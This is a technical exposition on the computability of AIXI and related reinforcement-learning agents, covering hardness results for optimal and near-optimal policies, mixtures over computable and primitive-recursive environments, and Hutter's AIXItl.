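A single lower semicomputable environment can make exact optimality much harder, because two actions may have equal value only if infinitely many programs halt. Leike proves this in full for the recursive value, which counts every reward the agent receives. His construction works for any Pi-2 question, such as whether program n halts on every input.

The environment first displays a random number n, encoded as before. It also draws a secret number i = 0, 1, 2, … with probability 2⁻ⁱ⁻¹. Then the agent chooses between two actions:

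- Action B gives a reward of 1 for ever.
- Action A makes the environment run program n on input i. If the program halts, the reward is 1 for ever. If not, the run never finishes and no further percept arrives.

Action B is worth 1, and action A is worth 1 minus the total probability of the inputs on which program n fails to halt. If the program fails to halt only on input 9, A is worth 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.999. If it halts on every input, the two actions tie. The policy in the proof prefers A in a tie, so it takes A exactly when program n halts on every input. Anyone who could look up this policy's actions could therefore answer every Pi-2 question.

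Under the iterative value, which ignores rewards in histories that end, Leike and Hutter encode even Sigma-3 questions, such as whether program n halts on all but finitely many inputs. Action A gives 0 forever. After action B, the environment tests the program on inputs i, i + 1, i + 2 and so on. It gives a reward of 1 after each success and ends if the program fails to halt on one of them. If it ends, the earlier rewards don't count, so B is worth more than 0 exactly when the program halts on every input from some i onward. Otherwise, the policy takes A. The encoding does not work for the recursive value, which still counts rewards received before the end.

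The weakness of both proofs is that they concern only the optimal policy that takes A in a tie. In each environment, B is optimal whatever the answer is, so a policy that always takes B is optimal and trivially computable. The hard part is following the tie-breaking rule, although Leike and Hutter themselves call the choice in a tie "irrelevant".

We can remove this dependence with a more symmetrical environment. Let program n run on a machine with a halting oracle and print "A", "B" or nothing. The statement that it prints "A" is Sigma-2, meaning that it is true exactly if some witness i passes a check for every k. The same holds for "B". The environment again displays n and draws a secret i. After the agent acts, the environment searches for a k that refutes i as a witness that program n prints the name of the chosen action. If it finds one, the reward is 1 forever. Otherwise, the agent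 receives no further percepts. An action is therefore worth less than 1 exactly if program n prints its name.

An optimal policy must therefore avoid whatever program n prints. If such a policy were limit computable, a machine with a halting oracle could compute it, and some program n could then print the action the policy takes, as in the earlier argument about ties. So no optimal policy in this environment is limit computable, however it breaks ties.

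### Near-optimal policies that solve the halting problem

The difference between A and B in these environments can be as small as we like, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε can ignore it. To show that near-optimal behaviour is also hard, Leike and Hutter need a difference of a fixed size. They also want the result to hold for AIXI itself, which plans in the universal mixture rather than in an environment they choose. They achieve both by changing the universal machine.

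They start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν. It gives the same percepts as ξ, with the same probabilities, until the observations have spelled out a number n. After that, action A gives a reward of ½ for ever. Action B gives 1 for ever if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + ⅛ · ξ

The new prior is still universal, by a lemma in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). Every environment keeps one eighth of its old weight, and ν receives an additional one half. These factors add up to less than one, which the definition of a prior allows here. We can picture the new machine as running every old program with three extra bits at the start.

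ν copies ξ until the question appears, so the history up to that point is not evidence for one over the other. ν therefore still has four times the weight of ξ when the agent has to choose. If ν had displayed n in its own way, the observations might have reduced its weight to almost nothing.

Nobody knows which action is better in ξ, but values lie between 0 and 1, so ξ can favour either action by at most 1. That gives two cases:

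- If program n halts, B is better than A by at least ½ · (1 − ½) − ⅛ · 1 = ⅛.
- If it does not halt, A is better than B by at least ½ · (½ − 0) − ⅛ · 1 = ⅛.

Leike and Hutter set ε to 1/9. A policy that takes the wrong action loses at least 1/8, so it is not ε-optimal. Every ε-optimal policy therefore takes B exactly when program n halts, and computing such a policy would solve the halting problem. Unlike the encodings that rely on ties, this argument covers every ε-optimal policy.

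The calculation uses the prior weights ½ and ⅛ where it should use posterior weights, which add up to one. Dividing both by their sum, ⅝, gives 4/5 and 1/5. This increases the gap from ⅛ to 1/5, so the theorem still holds. As ν's share of the prior grows, the gap approaches ½, so for every ε below ½ there is a universal machine on which ε-optimal behaviour solves the halting problem.

For the iterative value, the same method encodes a Pi-2 question. After B, the environment runs program n on one input after another, giving a reward of 1 as long as the program halts and ending if it does not. The iterative value of B in ν is then 1 if the program halts on every input and 0 otherwise. On this machine, no ε-optimal policy for the iterative value is limit computable, whereas the recursive value always has a limit-computable ε-optimal policy.

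Leike points out that the diagonal argument holds for every universal machine but proves only that optimal policies are uncomputable. The construction with ν proves a stronger result for near-optimal policies, but it needs one particular machine.

### How close the lower bounds come to the upper bounds

A lemma by Leike and Hutter makes the bounds easier to compare. It shows that any policy with a Sigma-n or Pi-n definition has both, and is therefore at Delta-n. This holds because there are finitely many actions, and the policy takes an action exactly if it takes none of the others. A Sigma-1-hard policy can therefore be no lower than Delta-2, a Pi-2-hard policy no lower than Delta-3, and a Sigma-3-hard policy no lower than Delta-4.

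The table gives the published bounds for an infinite discounted horizon. The hardness results for a single environment hold for an environment built for the proof, and those for AIXI hold for a universal machine built for the proof.

| Value | Agent plans in | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | a single environment | Delta-3, Pi-2-hard | Delta-2, Sigma-1-hard |
| Recursive | the universal mixture (AIXI) | Delta-3, Sigma-1-hard | Delta-2, Sigma-1-hard |
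| Iterative | a single environment | Delta-4, Sigma-3-hard | Delta-3, Pi-2-hard |
| Iterative | the universal mixture (AIXI) | Delta-4, Pi-2-hard | Delta-3, Pi-2-hard |

For ε-optimal policies, the upper and lower bounds match in every row. For exactly optimal policies, they match for a single environment, given the rule for ties, but are one level apart for AIXI. With the recursive value, the upper bound for AIXI is Delta-3, and the lower bound rules out only levels below Delta-2. The published theorems therefore do not settle whether an exactly optimal AIXI is limit computable (Delta-2).

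Summaries of this work often claim more than the theorems prove. Leike and Hutter write in the abstract of their journal version that they show AIXI is not limit computable, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the claim in a footnote. The theorems support it for the iterative value on a suitable machine. For the recursive value, Leike's thesis makes the same claim but lists only Sigma-1-hardness for AIXI in its table. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) more cautiously describes AIXI without ε-approximation as a problem that "may be as hard as" Delta-3. It contrasts this with a variant of AIXI whose environments may consult a "reflective" oracle, for which a limit-computable version exists.

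The obstacle to a stronger theorem is that the encodings in ties require exact equality. If we mix a tie environment with ξ, then ξ will usually make one of the two actions slightly better, which breaks the tie. The construction with ν avoided this problem by making its gap larger than anything ξ could contribute, which is impossible when the gap may be zero.

We can avoid the obstacle by averaging ξ with a copy of itself in which A and B are swapped only at the step right after the observations have spelled out n. The average is still universal, by the same lemma. Under it, each future has the same probability at that step whether the agent takes A or B, so both actions have exactly the same value.

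We now mix this average, in equal parts, with the symmetrical tie environment from above, modified so that it copies the average until the number n is complete. The tie environment's rewards do not depend on any later action, so the agent can plan its later actions for the average alone. The average then adds the same amount to the values of A and B, and the tie environment alone determines which is better. Hence no optimal policy for this mixture is limit computable. So for the recursive value too, AIXI is not limit computable on at least one universal machine. The proof leaves open whether this is true of every universal machine, including the simple ones that a theorist might choose in practice.

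### Is near-optimal behaviour uncomputable on every machine?

The halting-problem result for ε-optimal policies is also limited to chosen machines, and the diagonal argument, as Leike and Hutter state it, does not remove this limitation. If the computable policy π is only ε-optimal and the environment μ is built against it as before, the value of π still tends to 0, and deviating is still worth at least the current weight of μ. But an ε-optimal policy may forgo any gain smaller than ε, so a contradiction follows only if the weight of μ reaches ε.

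The weight of μ rises as the zeros accumulate, because other environments drop out, but every environment that would have produced the same zeros also remains. Suppose that μ has a prior weight of 0.001 and that environments in which the reward is always 0 have a total weight of 0.1. The weight of μ can never exceed 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01. With ε = 0.05, the policy π may therefore keep collecting zeros without violating its guarantee.

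On some universal machines, a computable policy even stays within ε of the optimum for as long as the agent follows it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives the construction, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing, and an environment ν that copies the original mixture ξ while the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ. After any history that π can produce, the weights of ν and ξ are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), respectively.

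Deviating from π gains nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so in the mixture it gains at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Leike and Hutter prove that π's action is the only optimal one as long as the value of π in ξ exceeds ε, so the agent would risk the punishment only if it expected almost nothing from π.

A computable policy can come close to AIXI on every machine if we measure performance only from the start. Leike and Hutter point out that such a policy can store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and do anything afterwards. Because of discounting, a large enough k makes the loss as small as we like, but the proof does not show how to fill in the table.

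ε-optimality, as defined, requires more than either of these results provides, because the loss must stay below ε even after histories that the policy itself would never produce. Given this requirement, a different environment can be used to prove that no computable policy is near-optimal, whichever universal machine is chosen. The argument takes only a few steps, but it does not appear in Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper or in Leike's thesis.

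Let π be any computable policy, and let μ′ be the environment that gives a reward of 1 at each step where the agent's action differs from π's, and 0 otherwise. One deviation no longer earns a permanent reward. Since μ′ is computable and deterministic, it has a positive prior weight w′.

For any finite sequence of actions, μ′ determines the rewards, and ξ assigns exactly those rewards a probability of at least w′. Over all such sequences, these probabilities therefore have a positive greatest lower bound g, and for some sequence the probability is at most 1.01 · g. Further actions can lower it, but not below g. So once the agent has taken that sequence of actions and received the rewards of μ′, ξ assigns a conditional probability of at least 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, to the rewards continuing to be those of μ′, whatever the agent does next.

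After this history, following π is worth at most 0.01 and always doing something else is worth at least 0.99, so π loses at least 0.98. Replacing 1.01 with a number closer to 1 brings the loss as close to 1 as we like. Therefore, for every ε below 1, no computable policy is ε-optimal for AIXI, on any universal machine and with any of the discount functions considered here that always give some weight to the future.

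This is consistent with the dogmatic prior, because the history on which π fails normally contains many deviations from π. The mixture assigns higher expected reward to contradicting π because of the evidence from these deviations, which an agent that follows π from the start never gathers.

The argument shows that near-optimal policies are uncomputable on every machine, but it does not show that they solve the halting problem on every machine. Leike and Hutter's proof of that stronger property requires the environment ν to outweigh the rest of the mixture whenever the policy faces the question about program n. On an arbitrary universal machine, such an environment may have too little weight to affect an ε-optimal choice.

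## What changes when every environment is a computable probability measure?

Two features of the universal class make AIXI hard to compute. A program cannot determine how accurate its probability estimates are, and an environment may stop producing percepts. Neither problem arises if the environment is a computable measure. Leike and Hutter point out that every lower semicomputable measure is computable. For a given sequence of actions, the probabilities of all percept sequences of a given length sum to one. A program can therefore raise its lower bounds until they sum to more than 1 − δ, and each bound is then less than δ below the true probability. If only two percepts are possible and their bounds have reached 0.62 and 0.37, the first has a probability between 0.62 and 0.63.

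### Cutting the tree at the effective horizon

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment μ. After a history h that ends just before step t, a program can find a near-optimal action as follows:

1. It chooses a step m so late that Γₘ/Γₜ, the share of the discount weight from step m onwards, is negligible.
2. It evaluates the expectimax formula from step t to step m − 1 and counts all later rewards as zero.
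3. It takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The cut lowers the optimal value by at most this share. The remaining tree is finite. To calculate its value, the program takes finitely many sums, products and maxima of numbers it can approximate to any accuracy, then divides by μ(h). Leike and Hutter call the first m at which the neglected share falls below ε/2 the ε/2-effective horizon.

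Small losses add up over later choices, as they do for AIXI, so the program needs a tighter tolerance than ε for each choice. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each choice may lose up to 0.01 in value, so it is enough to estimate every action's value to within 0.005. Rewards beyond a horizon of 57 steps carry less than 0.0025 of the total weight, which leaves 0.0025 for rounding errors.

The horizon can grow over time. If the weight of step t is 1/(t(t + 1)), then Γₜ = 1/t and the neglected share is t/m. To neglect only 5 per cent of the weight, an agent at step t must plan up to step 20t, so at step 1,000 it looks 19,000 steps ahead.

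An exactly optimal action is limit computable. Here an ordinary program can eliminate inferior actions one by one by lengthening the horizon and refining its estimates, whereas the same procedure for AIXI needs a halting oracle.

### Conditions on the discount weights and the percepts

Leike and Hutter state this theorem for any computable discount function, but their proof also requires the effective horizon to be computable. It isn't always, because computable weights can have an uncomputable sum. For example, let e₁, e₂, … be a computable list, without repetition, of the numbers of all programs that halt, and let the weight of step t be 4 to the power −eₜ. Every weight is computable, but the sum encodes the halting problem.

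With these weights, even near-optimal behaviour can be uncomputable. Suppose an agent can take, invest or wait at each step. Taking gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards. Investing gives nothing now and 1 at every later step. Waiting gives nothing now and leaves the agent with the same choice at the next step. At infinitely many steps t, all programs later in the list have higher numbers than eₜ. The later weights then sum to at most a third of γₜ, so taking is worth at least 3/4 and the other two actions at most 1/4. An ε-optimal policy with ε below ½ must therefore take at each of these steps.

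Conversely, if the policy takes at step t, investing cannot be better by ε or more, and a short calculation gives Γₜ₊₁ < 3γₜ. To find out whether program p halts, we find a step t where the policy takes and 3γₜ is less than 4⁻ᵖ. Every later weight is then too small to be p's, so p halts only if it is among the first t entries. We can therefore use the policy to solve the halting problem. The theorem holds if the sum of the weights is also computable, as it is for geometric discounting.

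The finite set of percepts also matters. With finitely many percepts, the agent updates on a history by dividing one probability by another, but this is impossible if the percept is a real number that has probability zero. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs two computable random variables between 0 and 1 such that the conditional distribution of the first, given the second, encodes the halting problem. An agent that observed the second variable exactly could not compute its beliefs about the first, even in a known computable environment. The paper also proves that conditioning becomes computable again if independent noise with a bounded computable density corrupts the measurement.

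### Exact optimality and inseparable sets

Leike and Hutter list only upper bounds for a known measure. The self-referential decision problems in the discussion of ties imply that exactly optimal policies can be uncomputable. Our own derivation uses a slightly different environment to determine how hard such policies are to compute.

The environment displays a random number n, encoded as before, and the agent chooses A or B. By default, each action gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. If program n halts after s steps, the probability of reward 1 rises by 2⁻ˢ⁻¹ for A if the output is 0, or for B if the output is 1. No further rewards follow. The environment is computable because running program n for k steps determines both reward probabilities to within 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹.

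An optimal policy must choose A for every program that outputs 0 and B for every program that outputs 1. For all other programs, the two actions tie and the policy may choose either. If such a policy were computable, a program could compute which action the policy chooses for it, then output 1 if that action is A and 0 if it is B. The policy's choice for that program would then be wrong. So no optimal policy in this environment is computable, however it breaks ties. Logicians call the two sets of programs recursively inseparable, meaning that no computable set contains all of one and none of the other.

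Separating the two groups is easier than solving the halting problem, because either answer is acceptable for programs that never halt. Exact planning in general is also easier than the halting problem. In a computable environment, a policy is optimal if it never takes an action that a program could eventually prove to be worse than another. The low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972, applies to every problem where each choice has finitely many options and a program can detect any violation. It guarantees a solution that cannot be used to solve the halting problem. A fixed tie-breaking rule can make planning as hard as the halting problem. If A always gives ½, and B gives ½ plus a bonus that is present only when program n halts, then the optimal policy that prefers A in ties takes B exactly when n halts.

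The same two groups of programs also create a problem with histories of probability zero. Suppose that, after displaying n, the environment shows a star with probability 2⁻ˢ if program n halts after s steps, and never shows one if program n does not halt. After a star, action A earns 1 if program n output 0, action B earns 1 if it output 1, and the wrong action earns 0. The probability of every finite history is computable. A program can act optimally by running program n after a star, but it would run forever after a star that has probability zero. A program that output an action after every history, including the impossible ones, and was even ε-optimal on the possible ones would separate the two groups, which no program can do. "Computable" must therefore mean only that the program outputs an action after every history of positive probability, unless the environment also has computable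 next-percept probabilities after the impossible histories.

### Classes that a program can list

The result for a single environment extends to many classes, because the Bayes mixture is itself an environment. The class must be effectively listable, meaning that one algorithm, given i, x and a required accuracy, can approximate the probability that the i-th environment assigns to x. The weights must also be computable and sum to one.

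To compute the mixture ξ(x) to within δ, a program adds up the environments' weights until less than δ/2 remains. It then computes the probability of x in each of those environments to within δ/2 and ignores the rest. With weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the first 11 environments are enough for an accuracy of one in a thousand. Longer histories need more environments, though always finitely many, because the agent divides by ξ(h). If ξ(h) is one in a million, predictions correct to about 0.002 require ξ to within 10⁻⁹, which takes the first 31 environments.

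The mixture is then a computable measure, so ε-optimal policies are computable and optimal ones are limit computable. Examples include any finite list of computable environments, all coins with rational bias, and the primitive-recursive environments. The argument requires computable weights. With weights like AIXI's, which a program can only approximate from below, an environment whose weight seemed negligible may later turn out to matter, even if a program can list the class.

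### Why all computable measures cannot be listed

The class of all computable measures does not meet the condition. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) gives the standard diagonal argument for sequences without actions. Let ν be any computable semimeasure that gives every string a positive probability. A program can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol with a relatively low conditional probability under ν. It can only approximate ν, so it can't always identify the less likely of two symbols, but it can keep the conditional probability of the n-th symbol below ½ · (1 + 1/n²). The factors (1 + 1/n²) multiply to less than 4, so ν gives the first n symbols a probability of at most 4 · 2⁻ⁿ.

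The measure that gives this sequence probability 1 is computable. If ν were a mixture that gave this measure a positive weight w, ν would give the sequence probability at least w, which it does not. So no computable mixture gives positive weight to every computable measure. An effective list of the computable measures would yield such a mixture, so no such list exists. Both results also hold for environments with actions, since some of these environments ignore the actions.

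Hutter and Muchnik (2004), in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, had already studied a mixture D of all computable measures. They list all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν₁, ν₂, …, leave out those that are not measures, and give each remaining νᵢ the weight i⁻⁶ · 2⁻ⁱ. They wanted to improve prediction. The predictions of a universal semimeasure converge to the true probabilities with probability one, but Hutter and Muchnik construct a universal semimeasure whose predictions fail to converge on a particular random sequence of fair coin flips. At a constant fraction of the steps, it gives the next symbol a probability of at least 2/3 instead of ½. The predictions of D converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, meaning one that passes every effective statistical test.

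Hutter and Muchnik conjecture that D is not limit computable, whether or not it is normalised to a total probability of one. They consider the question of little interest because a more convenient mixture, W, serves the same purpose. W replaces each semimeasure with a version that keeps its probabilities for strings of length n only if they sum to more than 1 − 1/n. A measure therefore keeps all its probabilities, while any other semimeasure is cut to zero beyond some length. A program can list these versions, so W is lower semicomputable, and normalising it gives a limit-computable measure. But W still includes the truncated semimeasures, so it is not a mixture of measures alone.

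### A limit-computable mixture of all computable measures

In August 2026, Cole Wyeth described a limit-computable mixture that contains only computable measures. He worked out the algorithm with Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter. The proof has not been peer-reviewed. The construction assigns a computable measure to every program, without trying to identify which programs already compute one. If a program does compute a measure, the construction assigns it that measure.

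Treat program i as if it reported, for any string x and accuracy k, a short interval that contains the probability of x. The construction puts all such requests in a fixed order. At stage t, it does the following:

1. It runs the program on the first request, the second and so on, for at most t steps each, and stops at the first request that the program has not answered in that time.
2. It adds each answer to a list of constraints, but stops for good if an answer has the wrong form or if no probability measure could satisfy all the constraints. A program can check this because the constraints are finitely many linear inequalities.
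3. It selects one measure that satisfies the list, by giving as much probability as possible to the strings that come first in alphabetical order.

Suppose that a program answers two requests about the string 0 and then runs forever on the third:

| Answers received | Constraint on the probability of 0 | Selected probability of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 |
| the first | between 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
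| the first two | between 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.7 |
| no more, at any later stage | between 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.7 |

The selected measures converge for every program. If program i computes a measure, it eventually answers each request and the intervals shrink to the correct values. If it does not, only finitely many constraints join the list, and the selected measure eventually stops changing. In the example, the final measure gives probability 0.7 to the sequence 000… and 0.3 to 1000…, and is computable. We cannot tell at any stage whether more constraints will follow, so we generally cannot find a program for the final measure.

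Let μᵢ be the final measure for program i and let the weights wᵢ be computable and sum to one. The mixture is

w₁ · μ₁(x) + w₂ · μ₂(x) + w₃ · μ₃(x) + …

At stage t, a program adds the first t terms, using the measures selected so far. Each term converges and the total weight of the remaining terms goes to zero, so the sums converge. The components are exactly the computable measures.

This construction leaves open the conjecture about D, which gives no weight to programs that fail. A short calculation shows that D is not limit computable before rescaling, as conjectured, if we use a standard list in which a program can find the index of any semimeasure from its definition. The weight of ν₁ is 0.5, and all the other weights together are about 0.004, so we can tell from the total weight of D whether ν₁ is a measure. We can then subtract its contribution and continue with ν₂, because each weight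 exceeds the sum of all later ones. If D were limit computable, a machine with a halting oracle could therefore decide which semimeasures are measures. No such machine can do this, because the problem is as hard as deciding which programs halt on every input, which is Pi-2-complete. The calculation does not settle the conjecture for the rescaled version of D.

### What an agent that acts would need

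Wyeth's proof concerns sequence prediction, where there are no actions. To extend it, we have to replace strings by histories and require the probabilities to be consistent after every action. If ν(h) is the probability of the percepts in h given its actions, then for every history h and every action a,

Σₑ ν(h a e) = ν(h)

and ν of the empty history must be 1. With finite sets of actions and percepts, any finite list of constraints still leads to finitely many linear equations and inequalities. A program can check whether they have a solution and select one by a fixed rule, for example by preferring percepts that come first in some order. The convergence argument is unchanged. The extension therefore appears to need no new idea, although it requires a full written proof.

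Planning in the resulting mixture has the same upper bounds as AIXI under the recursive value: Delta-2 for an ε-optimal policy and Delta-3 for an optimal one. The argument for the normalised mixture also proves them here. Uncomputable sums of discount weights do not raise these bounds, since the sums are limit computable. The new mixture's advantage is that none of its environments can end, so missing probability doesn't have to be interpreted as either death or ignorance.

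Near-optimal planning remains uncomputable for this class. For any computable policy, the environment that rewards an agent for deviating from it is a computable measure, so it has positive weight here too. The argument from the previous section still applies, so no computable policy is ε-optimal for any ε below 1. Any class for which a program can compute near-optimal actions must therefore leave out some computable environments.

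## What do primitive-recursive and time-bounded environments make computable?

Near-optimal planning is computable if a program can list the environments in the class and approximate their probabilities to a known accuracy. One way to get such a list is to write the environments in a programming language in which every program halts. The primitive-recursive functions come from such a language and include almost every function that people compute in practice. Explicit limits on running time narrow the class further. Two well-known constructions, AIXItl and the speed priors, also use such limits and are computable, but they address somewhat different problems.

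### Programs whose loops have fixed bounds

A primitive-recursive function is a function on whole numbers that a loop program can compute. Loop programs use only ordinary arithmetic and for-loops, and they fix the number of repetitions before each loop begins, so they halt on every input. A computer can recognise a loop program from its text, so it can list all the primitive-recursive functions as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with unrestricted programs, where no algorithm can separate those that always produce an output from those that do not.

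Loop programs can still take a very long time to run. A loop that starts with 1 and doubles it n times computes 2ⁿ. A second loop around the first can repeat the exponentiation to compute a tower of n twos, which is 16 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4, and a number with 19,729 digits for n = 5. Any program whose running time stays below some primitive-recursive function computes a primitive-recursive function, because a for-loop can simulate it for that many steps. The class therefore leaves out only functions that no program can compute within such a bound. One of them is d(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1, which is computable but differs from every function on the list.

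### The class and its mixture

Each function on the list defines an environment. We encode a history h, an action a and a possible next percept e as a single number and treat the output of fᵢ as a weight for e. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a probability:

νᵢ(e | h, a) = fᵢ(h, a, e) / Σₑ′ fᵢ(h, a, e′)

If there are two percepts with weights 3 and 1, their probabilities are ¾ and ¼. If all the weights are zero, we give every percept the same probability. Every νᵢ is then a measure, and a program can compute its probabilities as exact fractions.

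This class contains every POMDP with finitely many states and rational probabilities. It does not contain a coin that lands heads with probability 1/√2, but it contains a substitute that rounds the probabilities of heads and tails at step t to within 2⁻ᵗ⁻³. The rounding errors shrink so quickly that no sequence of tosses becomes less likely by more than a factor of two.

With prior weights 2⁻ⁱ⁻¹, the mixture is

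ξ = ½ · ν₀ + ¼ · ν₁ + ⅛ · ν₂ + …

The terms after the first N add at most 2⁻ᴺ, so ξ is a computable measure. The truncated search from the previous section therefore gives computable ε-optimal policies.

The number of environments needed to cover most of the posterior weight grows at most linearly with the length of the history. The class includes the environment that gives all percepts equal probability. If there are two percepts and this environment comes first on the list, a history of n steps has mixture probability at least 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. The first n + 6 environments then have more than 95 per cent of the posterior weight. The equal-probability environment also gives every history a positive mixture probability, so the agent never divides by zero when it computes the posterior.

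Exactly optimal actions can remain uncomputable even when every environment is primitive recursive. To show this, we can split the previous section's example with inseparable sets into many environments. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, environment k displays a random number n and runs program n for k steps. If the program halts at exactly step k, action A earns 1 when the output is 0, and action B earns 1 when the output is 1. All other rewards are 0. In a mixture of all these environments, an optimal policy must again choose A for every program that outputs 0 and B for every program that outputs 1, which no computable policy can do.

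The swapping argument used earlier for AIXI extends this result to the whole class, for suitable computable weights. Half the prior weight goes to the environments just described. The other half goes to all the environments in the class, each paired with an equally weighted copy that swaps A and B at the step after n appears, so this half favours neither action.

### What one action value costs

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that an agent needs the value of one action to within 0.1. The history so far has mixture probability 0.01. The agent can then make two cuts:

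- **Horizon:** The rewards after the next 29 steps have 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, of the remaining discount weight.
- **Environments:** The environments after the first 11 have a total prior weight of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Even if all of them had predicted the history with certainty, their posterior weight would be at most 0.0005/0.01, or about 0.05 (0.049 before rounding).

Together, the two cuts change the value by less than 0.1. But with two actions and two percepts, the search tree has 4²⁹ branches, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁷, half of which begin with the action in question. A computer that processed a billion branches per second would take about nine years to search the whole tree. This assumes that the 11 environments are quick to evaluate. If one of them computes a tower of twos whose height is the length of the history, the computer may not finish even one branch.

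To keep the whole policy within 0.1 of the optimum, the agent needs the tighter accuracy of 0.005 and the 57-step horizon from the previous section. The first 16 environments are then enough, only a few more than for the looser accuracy, but the search tree is much larger, with about 2 × 10³⁴ branches.

### Primitive-recursive environments in the literature

The claim that near-optimal planning is computable for this class appears to be folklore. It follows in a few lines from the existence of the list, and the closest published works prove other results.

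*Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) uses primitive-recursive functions to limit the running time of environments in a prediction game. At each step, the agent and a deterministic environment both choose 0 or 1, and the agent wins the round if the digits match. The environment's choice may depend on the agent's earlier choices. An agent passes an environment if it loses only finitely many rounds. Level m of Hibbard's hierarchy contains the environments whose running time eventually stays below a bound computed from the first m primitive-recursive functions. The agent's score is the highest level at which it passes every environment.

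In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) correct a small error in this definition by taking the running time at each step to be the longest over all inputs of that length. They describe an agent that passes a chosen level. At step n, the agent runs the first n programs within the time limit for that level, discards those that contradict the history, and copies the prediction of the first one left. If the real environment is program 100, then once the agent has reached step 100 and the time limit holds, each of the 99 earlier programs can cause at most one mistake, and after those mistakes the agent always wins.

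This agent needs no prior and doesn't maximise expected reward, so the result does not give a Bayes-optimal policy. Bienvenu and colleagues describe essentially the same method for learning a primitive-recursive sequence, in which the learner always guesses the first function on the list that fits the data.

The score is uncomputable. Alexander and Hibbard prove this with an agent that plays badly until program M halts and then plays well. It scores higher than an agent that always plays badly if and only if M halts. They conjecture that the score would be strictly higher in the arithmetical hierarchy if all total computable functions replaced the primitive-recursive ones, since no program can list the total computable functions.

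Susumu Katayama's work is closer to Bayesian planning. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) replaces the universal machine in AIXI's definition with a language in which every program terminates, such as a typed lambda calculus. Katayama argues that such a language is more powerful than a time limit because it can simulate any Turing machine with a timeout. According to the survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Katayama's agent reads possible environments from an infinite stream that it can stop at any point, but the computation time remains impractical. Stopping the stream resembles cutting the mixture ξ off after N terms.

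### A mixture of time-bounded environments

The most direct way to limit resources is to restrict the class to environments with short, fast programs. Hutter defines a mixture of this kind over all environments ρ whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps:

ξₜₗ(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡᵉⁿᵍᵗʰ⁽ᵖ⁾ · ρ(x), with length(ρ) in the exponent

At most about 2ˡ programs of that length need checking, so the class is finite. For a horizon of h steps, Hutter estimates the cost of one action as proportional to

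(number of actions × number of percepts)ʰ · 2ˡ · t

An agent that plans in this mixture is Bayes-optimal over a time-bounded class. If the programs output fractions and the agent's lifetime is finite, the agent can also recognise ties, because it compares exact values instead of approximations.

Hutter nevertheless considers this agent uninteresting in practice. Its guarantee compares it only with agents that search the whole tree by brute force in a single environment. In chess, it would beat any brute-force player that uses time t, but it would take 2ˡ times as long, and a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly. The guarantee does not cover practical chess programs, which avoid most of the search.

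### AIXItl: a contest between policies

To cover such programs, Hutter limits the programs that choose the actions instead of those that describe the environment. In his agent AIXItl, every candidate program receives the history and outputs an action and a claimed value. The claim is valid if it is at most the expected future reward the program would obtain in AIXI's universal mixture. AIXItl accepts a program only if there is a formal proof that its claims are valid after every history.

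The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the first step, it generates every string of a chosen length P and checks whether the string is a proof that some program's claims are valid.
2. It keeps the programs with such a proof and at most l bits.
3. At each step, it runs all of these programs for at most t steps and sets the claim of any program that misses the deadline to 0.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

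Without the proof requirement, a program could always win by claiming an enormous value. Programs can meet the requirement because the optimal value in the universal mixture, before division by the probability of the history, is lower semicomputable. A program can approximate this value from below for a fixed time and claim the result, which is provably not too high. With more time, such claims get arbitrarily close to the optimal value.

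Each step takes time of order 2ˡ · t, and the search for proofs before the first action takes time of order P² · 2ᴾ. For programs of 100 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰. For proofs of only 1,000 bits, the initial search would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps. Hutter notes that P is normally much larger than l, so the initial search takes most of the computation time over any realistic lifetime.

By Hutter's optimality theorem, AIXItl's claimed value after every history is at least as high as that of any program with at most l bits, at most t steps of computation per action and a validity proof of length at most P. These limits apply to policies. The environments in the mixture can be arbitrarily long and slow, so this is not Bayes-optimality over a time-bounded class. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* incorrectly describes AIXItl as considering only environment models up to length l.

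The theorem also concerns the values that programs claim, which may be far below their actual values. A program that acts well but cannot justify its actions may claim 0 and lose to a worse program with a better proof. Hutter acknowledges this limitation, though he doubts that good decisions can be completely separated from their justification in complex problems. He also notes that valid claims may be unprovable, or provable only by a proof longer than P.

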